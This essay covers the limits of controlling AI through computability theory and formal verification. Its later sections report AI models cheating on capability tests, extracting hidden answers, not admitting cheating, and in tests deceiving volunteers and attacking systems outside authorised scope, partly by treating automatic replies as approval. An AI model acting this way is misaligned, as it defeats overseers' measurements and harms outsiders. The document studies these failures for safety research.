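Nobody has proved that a better method does not exist. But mathematicians have proved that some problems have no shortcut past a certain point. For instance, a program can answer some yes-or-no questions in about n³ steps for an input of n symbols, but no program can answer them in about n² steps. Mathematicians have also proved that a similar system, Rule 110, can simulate any computer program, so some questions about its eventual behaviour are undecidable. Wolfram's unproved "Principle of Computational Equivalence" proposes that almost every process that is not obviously simple can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other, which would make irreducibility very common. Yampolskiy relies on something like this principle when he applies the idea to AI, since nobody has proved that the AI systems people actually build are irreducible.

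Even a process with no shortcut can have limits that are easy to work out. A Rule 30 pattern that starts from one cell can grow by only one cell on each side at each step, so after a thousand steps it is at most 2,001 cells wide. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in 2004 that some systems of this kind become predictable if the observer ignores the fine detail and follows an approximation. Such an approximation may be enough for control, provided it does not leave out the harmful act that the control is meant to prevent.

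### One program at a time

An undecidable problem contains infinitely many questions, and the theorems rule out a single method that answers them all. Each question still has an answer, and somebody may find it. Goldbach's conjecture is unsolved rather than undecidable in this sense, because it is a single question that mathematicians have not yet answered.

A similar program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859, and delete the file if it found one. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether it would ever do so. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then published a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every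 logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The program will therefore never find a counterexample, so it will never delete the file.

Mathematicians do not yet understand why the proof works. Hindustan Times reports that Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. Someone who only wants to keep the file can do without the explanation, as long as they trust the checking software and are sure it checked the statement they care about.

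However, working case by case never ends. In a contest called the busy beaver, mathematicians look among all Turing machines with a given number of states for the one that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before it halts. A machine with five states and two symbols has only ten rules, yet the record-holder from 1989 runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that researchers believed about 40 other five-state machines would never halt but had not been able to prove it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 and confirmed the record. But the problem starts again for each larger number of states, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that the algorithm needed to solve it must grow more complex without limit.

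Some individual programs may also be impossible to predict. For example, a program could check every possible proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and stop if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program will run forever, but Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. Engineers rarely need to rely on such a program.

### Programs that people can analyse

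Engineers can restrict which programs they accept. If a programming language allows only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, every program in it halts, and nobody needs to solve the halting problem. A checker can also reject any program that it cannot prove safe. Many compilers reject a program that might try to multiply a name by a number, even if the faulty line would never run.

By Rice's theorem, a checker that always finishes and never passes a harmful program must refuse some harmless ones, because otherwise it would correctly decide whether every program is harmful. It might refuse the Goldbach program just because that program contains an instruction to delete a file. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so that the control program must allow everything harmless. A cautious checker does not meet that definition, but it could still keep people safe.

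Another option is to wait until a program tries to do something before deciding whether to allow it. An operating system can refuse any request to delete a protected file without predicting which programs will make one. This works well when the harmful act is easy to recognise, but much less well for an agent that writes emails, because the harm in an email may depend on who reads it and what they do next.

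Alfonseca and colleagues reject the idea of restricting programs. They argue that a superintelligence would use a language that can express any program, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and that problems such as epidemics and climate change require all this. But people can also write simple programs in such a language. Whether anyone could build a system that is both easy to analyse and able to help with epidemics is a question of engineering, not computability theory.

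In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure can determine for an arbitrary AI model whether its outputs meet a given non-trivial standard of alignment, meaning agreement with what people want. But they also argue that engineers could build AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Alignment would then come from the design, and nobody would have to test the finished model for it. They add that the standard should require every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

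Halting makes a system easier to analyse, but it does not guarantee that the system is safe. Suppose someone changes the Goldbach program to take a number as input, check the even numbers up to that number, and then stop. The new program always halts, but whether any input makes it delete the file is still the same unsolved problem. When engineers build a system from parts proved to have a property, the combined system must also have that property. An operation that reads a private file and one that sends a message may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file.

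The proof by Melo and colleagues also covers far more than the AI models in use. A language model with fixed weights does a set amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces, so it always halts if its developers limit the length of its answers. It can also take in only a limited amount of text, so somebody with unlimited time could test it on every possible input. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to such a model on its own. A model with access to a command line is closer to an arbitrary program because it can write and run new software, although limits on time and memory would make that finite too. The same questions apply to any other proof that alignment is impossible: whether it is about every conceivable model or the one that somebody means to use, and whether it requires a checker that never rejects a harmless system.

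### Finite machines

Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem is decidable for all of them. A machine with k bits of memory has 2ᵏ possible states. If it takes no input and is ever in the same state twice, it will repeat itself forever. If such a machine is still running after more than 2ᵏ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will never halt.

The limit can change whether the program deletes the file. Many programs store a whole number in 64 bits, so the largest value they can hold is 2⁶⁴ − 1, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. In some languages, adding 2 to the largest even number in that range gives 0. If the Goldbach program gets that far, n becomes 0, which is not the sum of two primes, and the program deletes the file. On such a machine, the program therefore eventually deletes the file whether or not the conjecture is true, though at a billion numbers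 a second this could take up to 292 years.

Usually, however, finiteness is little help. One kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many to wait for one to repeat. Testing every input is also impractical. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A language model that distinguishes 100,000 different pieces of text has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are a thousand pieces long.

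A proof can show that a program is correct for every input, even when there are too many inputs to test. Suppose the program with two 64-bit inputs adds them one binary digit at a time, the way children learn to add in columns. In each column it combines two digits and a carry, each of which is 0 or 1, so there are only eight cases to check. If all eight are right and each column passes its carry to the next one correctly, the program is right for all 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs. The proof is short because addition has an exact definition and the program repeats the same simple step in every column. As Mao and Hong pointed out, most of what people ask of a language model has no such definition. The model's weights also do not divide into simple, identical parts that could be checked this way.

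## What verified software shows about guarantees

A short proof can cover every input to a program that adds two numbers. Engineers have written the same kind of proof for an operating-system kernel and a compiler, each thousands of lines long. This method, called formal verification, proves mathematically that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions. Verified programs are the best evidence that programming can be enough to control a computer system in the strict sense. Their guarantees depend on what the specification covers and whether the assumptions hold.

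### Proving that a program sorts

A sorting function takes a list and returns it in order. Here is one way to write it:

```
sort(list):
    if list is empty, return it
    otherwise return insert(first item, sort(the rest))

insert(x, list):
    if list is empty or x <= its first item, return x followed by list
    otherwise return the first item followed by insert(x, the rest)
```

Given 3, 1, 2, the function first sorts 1, 2 and then moves 3 along that list until it reaches its place at the end. Suppose the specification is that the output is in order for every input. The proof goes like this:

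1. Inserting x into an empty list gives a list of one item, which is in order.
2. If x is no larger than the first item of an ordered list, putting x in front keeps the list in order.
3. Otherwise the first item stays in front and the function inserts x into the rest, which is a shorter list. If insertion works for shorter lists, the result is in order. It contains only x and the old items, none of them smaller than the first item, so the whole list is in order.
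4. Insertion therefore works for lists of length 0, then 1, then 2, and so on for every length.
5. Sorting an empty list returns an empty list, and sorting a longer one inserts an item into a list that is already sorted. The output is always in order.

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. It rejects a proof that skips a case, even when the proof's author thinks the case is obvious.

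A proof that a sorting program always returns a list in order can be correct, but that specification is too weak. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets it, because an empty list has no items out of order. Requiring every input value to appear in the output rules that program out but still allows one that turns 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3. The specification has to require that each value appears exactly as often in the output as in the input. Even then, it doesn't limit how much time or memory the program uses.

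### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires.

The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should achieve, a more detailed design that adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code that runs. They proved that every step of the C code corresponds to a step the design allows, and that every step of the design corresponds to one the abstract specification allows. The C code therefore can never do anything the abstract specification forbids.

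The team also proved that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no request can subvert it, not even a malicious one. They assumed nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. In the mathematical model, these programs can change any memory they have access to in any way. The guarantee therefore holds for programs that nobody can predict, which would include a learned system. Its owners could know that the kernel would meet its specification without understanding the system's weights. They would still have to decide what access to give the system, since a correct kernel will deliver a harmful email from a program with permission to send it.

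Rice's theorem did not rule out the proof, because the team needed to verify only one program and could design it to make the proof easier. They ran the kernel on a single processor and switched off most interrupts while it ran, since proofs about overlapping tasks are much harder.

The proof took much more work than the kernel itself. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The proof has 200,000 lines. Designing and coding the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for tools that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years.

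The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes proofs that the kernel enforces its access rules and that the binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C code. The second proof removes the need to trust the compiler. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind seL4, the assembly code is still assumed to be correct, and users may expect things of the kernel that no proved property covers. Klein and colleagues had already granted that a cynic could say the code now has exactly the same bugs as its specification, but they replied that the specification is a third of the size of the code and easier to reason about.

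### The CompCert compiler

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into a wrong one. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy describes CompCert, which translates most of the C language into processor instructions. He proves that if CompCert produces a program, that program behaves as the source code prescribes, provided the source code does nothing undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert may also refuse to compile something, and Leroy points out that a compiler that always refused would count as verified, "although useless".

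In 2009 CompCert consisted of 42,000 lines written for the Coq proof assistant, about three-quarters of them proof, and had taken three person-years of work. AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, later reported that the proof was 100,000 lines long and had taken six person-years.

Leroy verified some parts of the compiler indirectly. One step assigns a program's variables to the processor's few fast storage slots, and two variables in use at the same time must never share a slot. The method for finding a good assignment is hard to prove correct, so an unproved program finds one and a small, proved checker examines it. If the check fails, compilation stops. This makes the compiler as safe as if Leroy had proved the search itself. The same arrangement could work for a learned system whose answers are easier to check than to find.

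Leroy also lists what users still had to trust, including the parser that reads the source code, the assembler, Coq itself, and the mathematical definitions of C and of the processor's language. Industry now relies on CompCert. In March 2026 the project announced that the compiler had passed qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft.

### Where testers found faults

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) examined how often compilers go wrong. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers.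 Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler that had been partly proved correct. They found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in the part that translated C into the simpler language where the proof began. In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the space available, because the definition of the processor's language had left out the limit, but the assembler caught these errors. After the developers extended the proof to more of the compiler, tests using about six years of processor time found no wrong code in the new version. No other compiler in the study had this result.

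Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when messages get lost or a server fails. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Part of the system | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 |
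| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about its surroundings. Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive each request in one piece, so the server crashed when a request arrived in two. Another crash began in code generated from the proved part, where a function that called itself repeatedly ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The sorting function above could fail the same way on a long enough list, since its proof doesn't cover memory use either.

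IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior. If the request were a payment, the customer could pay twice. The developers answered that they had known about the omission and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they were proving. In a worse case, one of IronFleet's tools failed to detect the message that the proving software had crashed, and reported any program as verified.

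Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in the protocols themselves and found none. In four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs in a single year's reports. Those systems are much larger and have far more users to notice faults, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But in both studies, the faults in verified software lay in the assumptions, the tools and the unproved code. When a program has a good specification, a proof therefore comes very close to providing the guarantee people hope for.

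### Proofs about neural networks

The guarantees of verified software do not carry over easily to learned systems, because engineers have to prove something about the weights as well as the code that multiplies them.

Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two nodes. Each node passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. One node receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is their sum. Each node gives at most 1, so adding their maximums proves only that the output never exceeds 2. Splitting the problem into two cases proves that it never exceeds 1. If x is positive, the second node gives 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first node gives 0 and the output is −x. Neither can be more than 1. But each extra node can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 nodes could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

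In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method for proving properties of neural networks that splits a node's behavior into separate cases only when necessary. They applied it to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. This version used 45 networks with 300 of these nodes each. Each network used five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, to score five possible pieces of advice. The researchers proved, for example, that networks would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs that broke some of the rules they tested, and some checks ran out of time. The proofs covered only the advice, so proving that aircraft following it will not collide would also require a model of how they fly.

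Verification tools have improved a great deal since. By 2025 the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, included image classifiers with millions of weights, and one with about 138 million. The property they usually check is that no change below a certain size to one particular picture will change its label. A proof of this applies only to that picture and doesn't show that the label is right. The largest openly released language models have about a trillion weights, roughly seven thousand times as many as the 138-million-weight classifier.

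Many of these proofs also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used the rounding errors to find altered pictures that fooled a classifier after a tool had certified that no such pictures existed.

### Why nobody can prove that a model does not deceive

Faster verification tools would not help with a property that nobody has been able to state. Suppose a company wants to prove that its language model does not deceive people. It could specify that the model never produces a false sentence, but checking this would require a complete list of true sentences. The rule would also forbid fiction and count every honest mistake as deception, while allowing true statements chosen to mislead.

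A better specification would forbid the model from saying something it believes is false in order to make someone else believe it. This is closer to what people mean by deception, but it requires defining belief and intention in terms of weights and calculations, and including some account of what the reader will conclude. Researchers have proposed such formal definitions but have not agreed on one, and nobody knows how to locate a large model's beliefs and intentions reliably enough to apply it. A model could also meet the specification simply by never answering anything.

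Companies can still prove narrower things, such as that the conventional code around a model will block every payment above a limit.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend guarantees much further. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI should provide a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

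For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows and how demand varies, and the specification might require that no line carries more than its safe load. The verifier could check each plan before anyone carried it out. The part that finds the plan could then remain unproved, like the part of CompCert that assigns storage slots.

Critics doubt the world model most. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the approximation behind it. Engineers know how electricity behaves in a cable, but nobody has a comparable model of how a new molecule affects the human body or how a message affects a voter. Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI involve effects like these. Dickson also pointed out that someone relying on a proof about a machine would need to inspect the hardware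 to be sure it was the machine the proof describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models will be imperfect, and want them to represent their own uncertainty. That helps with known gaps, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity, but less with possibilities the modellers never considered. Verdi's developers knew computer networks well and were still wrong about how requests arrive, in a system vastly simpler than a society. The evidence from verified software therefore supports the proposal for power grids, payment limits and other tasks with well-understood surroundings, but gives little reason to expect a guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

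### Proofs written by AI models

Proofs, at least, are getting easier to produce. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that meet them, along with proofs. The models, which are already old, succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but on only 27 per cent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the steps.

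People don't have to trust the model that writes such a proof, because the proof assistant checks every step. This makes proofs unusually safe to request from an unpredictable system. But the proof assistant cannot check whether the specification is what people want. If the model also writes the specification for a sorting program, that specification may require only that the output be in order, and a person has to notice that items could be missing. That person has only two conditions to read for sorting, but the abstract specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines long.

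## Experiments in which AI systems met a goal in unintended ways

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. A programmer is unlikely to write such a program by accident, but training can easily produce the equivalent because it reinforces whatever scores well. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on the measure used to train or test it without doing what the measure was meant to track. Experiments can show how often this happens and whether clearer instructions prevent it.

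### An invented boat race

Suppose a racing game lasts ten minutes. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A boat that crosses the finish line earns 1,000 points once and then stops. A boat that circles past a floating target earns 50 points every five seconds. The designers want a program that wins races, so they train one to earn as many points as possible. The finish is two minutes away, which leaves these options:

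| Plan | Points |
|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 1,000 |
| Circle for eight minutes, then finish | 96 × 50 + 1,000 = 5,800 |
| Circle for ten minutes | 120 × 50 = 6,000 |

Going to the finish takes the boat two minutes and earns 1,000 points, but circling for those two minutes would earn 1,200. The program therefore scores highest if it never finishes.

The obvious fixes have flaws too. If the designers raise the prize for finishing to 10,000 points, the best plan is to circle for eight minutes and cross the line at the last moment, for a score of 14,800. If they remove the points for the target, the program gets no extra points for speed, so a boat that finishes in nine minutes scores as much as one that finishes in two. The designers would also have to reward speed, which they may not realize until they see a boat finish slowly.

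The program may learn to circle without ever having reached the finish. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and an algorithm makes the ones that led to points more likely. At first the boat steers almost at random. It scores immediately if it drifts into the target, but reaching the finish takes two minutes of good steering that earns no points along the way.

### Early cases

OpenAI described a very similar result in 2016, in a real game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The AI steering the boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, yet the AI scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

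Researchers in digital evolution had seen programs meet goals in unintended ways for decades. They let programs or simulated creatures reproduce with random changes and keep the ones that score best. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected cases from across the field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one case from the 1990s, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, expecting them to evolve ways of walking or crawling. Some instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which counted as moving fast.

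Lehman and colleagues note that such stories rarely reach scientific papers, because researchers fix the bug and carry on. The collection shows that many kinds of system find loopholes, but not how often, because Lehman and colleagues chose the cases for being surprising and nobody counted the experiments that went as planned.

### Wrong goals and badly learned goals

In the boat race, the designers set the wrong goal and the program learned to achieve it. Training can also go wrong when the goal is right. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained programs to collect a coin in a simple video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the programs often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct, but during training the programs got as much of it by running to the right as by looking for the coin, so training could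 not favour one over the other.

A better scoring rule would have fixed the problem in CoastRunners but not the one with the coin, which required more varied levels.

Language models make the two failures harder to separate because people give them goals twice, first when developers choose a reward for training and again when users write instructions. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model may learn to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If a user then asks for a general solution and gets this kind of code, the user's instruction was clear, but the developers had rewarded only passing the tests.

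### Cheating on capability tests

In June 2026, this kind of behaviour spoiled a measurement by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR was trying to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

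The result depended on how METR treated these attempts. If it counted them as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours, and if it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours.

None of the three figures is a good measure of programming ability. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for getting round a test instead of doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tasks take a person between a few minutes and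 a day, so the larger figures go far beyond anything METR tested. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but it concluded from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also cautioned that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating more systematically. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. The model is supposed to hack, but only within stated limits. AISI defined cheating as going outside those limits, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal. All the models tried to cheat, though AISI had not prompted them to. The Decoder reported rates for five models, ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Anthropic's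 Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

AISI treats its figures as lower limits because it used another AI model to search the records, and that model may have missed cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI inferred that the way developers train a model has a large influence on how much it cheats. When AISI asked the models afterwards what they had done, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

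### Effects beyond the training task

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, later published in *Nature*, gave a reason to think that reward hacking could spread beyond the kind of task that taught it, which would make it a more serious problem. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were answers to programming requests that contained security flaws but did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements in favour of harming people. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

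The researchers compared this model with two others. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in the one trained on secure code, or in the one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that the user had not asked for the flawed code.

The effect was smaller than the best-known figure, 20 per cent, suggests. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), that was the share of misaligned answers on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the share was 6 per cent. The comparison with secure code was also imperfect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the two sets of examples share less than 5 per cent of their prompts, so some of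 the difference could come from the requests rather than the answers. Later studies compared more closely matched examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models learned from good or bad advice on the same subjects, such as car repair, and only the bad advice made the models misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, had each model complete each one three times, and compared versions trained on insecure and secure code. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. In the completion from a model trained on secure code, the speaker ended the friendship. When the same model was trained on insecure code, the speaker threatened the person with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only 2 of the 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs. Both were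 very large, so someone who had tested only the smaller models would not have expected the effect.

Anthropic's researchers reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can have the same kind of effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe that study and reproduce its main result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could earn the reward only by exploiting a loophole, and the instructions hinted at the loopholes. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

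Jose and Stastny then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, a model acting as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged ten such measures into a misalignment score. In the five runs with loopholes and no countermeasure, misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, and the final scores were between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment did not rise in this way in models that never learned to hack.

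Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case largely prevented the wider effect, as Anthropic had found. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The model still hacked, but it scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to exploit a test does not also learn to break rules in general.

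Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same idea in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when they argued against it. But after the training with loopholes, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than all five runs without them. If the documents had no effect, the four highest scores would all fall in this group less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected the documents to improve the results, and when they questioned the model before the final stage of training, they saw no sign that the results would get worse.

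### Agents outside their authorised limits

In July 2026, a similar disregard for limits affected people outside the laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a challenge in a simulated network. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs (about 8 per cent), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

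AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive volunteers into accepting malicious code in a public software project. One volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The 8 per cent rate needs careful interpretation because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The ten runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

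In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions implied that the agent could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not say how they could use the internet. Agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so these faults do not explain every case. AISI had thought that a model trained to behave well might not need to be told not to deceive strangers.

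A test that AISI reported in September separates the two explanations better. This time the internet was simulated too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI then made the instructions more explicit, limiting Astra to a list of local systems, but it still sometimes completed an attack on the simulated internet.

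Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A better-worded reply might have stopped some of these attacks. But attacks continued after AISI restated the limits, and these are the clearest example in this section of training failing to instil a well-stated goal.

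### The objection that the tests provoke the behaviour

AISI gave the models internet access in the July runs. It also turned off their safety filters, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog. Such a test may seem designed to produce bad behaviour. The same objection applies to other experiments, such as Jose and Stastny's, in which the problems had no honest solution that would earn the reward. AISI itself says that nearly impossible tasks seem to make models more likely to break rules, and that the public cannot use the models in the configurations it tested.

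These rates therefore do not measure how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, but they are better evidence about whether training guarantees that it won't. The proof of the seL4 kernel holds even when the programs running on it are malicious, and engineers would not accept a kernel that met its specification only when nothing attacked it. A single run in which a model breaks a clear limit shows that its training did not provide such a guarantee.

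Test conditions also cannot explain why one model breaks the limits more often than another in the same test. But a model that does badly in one test may do well in another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. AISI found the opposite order.

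| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July: attempted cheating | 11.4% | 12.6% | not included |
| AISI, September: completed out-of-scope attack in simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | not included | 48% | 0% |

OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. AISI's results are consistent with this, since Astra may behave better in most coding work and worse when a hard security challenge gives it a reason to attack. Anyone deciding whether to use it would need results from tasks like their own. AISI adds that Astra may have behaved differently because it had detected signs of a simulation, which could have made the rate higher or lower than on a real network.

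### What reduces it

Developers can prevent some of these effects by changing how they train a model. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI does not let outsiders save copies of GPT-4o throughout training, so the researchers instead made each adjustment to its weights much smaller. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the coding performance.

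Closing the loopholes worked in Jose and Stastny's experiment, but someone has to find them first. Inoculation prompting doesn't require finding the loopholes, though the evidence for it is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

Further training can make a model look more repaired than it is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a similar model that was trained further on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding examples, misaligned answers returned on two of them.

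AISI is also adding detailed controls on network access to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. Such controls do not depend on what the model has learned, but someone has to foresee which connections are dangerous. In the July runs, the agents reached strangers through the internet connection that AISI had given them for downloading tools. They did not try to break out of the sealed environment that separated them from AISI's other systems.

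## How well people and tests predict what AI models will do

A developer can block a dangerous connection only if somebody has foreseen that an AI model might use it. Researchers have measured how well people predict a model's behavior when developers plan a new model, when users decide whether to rely on an answer, and when testers estimate how often something will go wrong. The predictions are fairly accurate for some of these purposes and very inaccurate for others.

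### Loss and abilities

Before developers train a large language model, they can predict one number well, its loss. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. If the model gave the right piece a probability of 25 per cent, the loss for that piece is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and at 50 per cent it is about 0.69.

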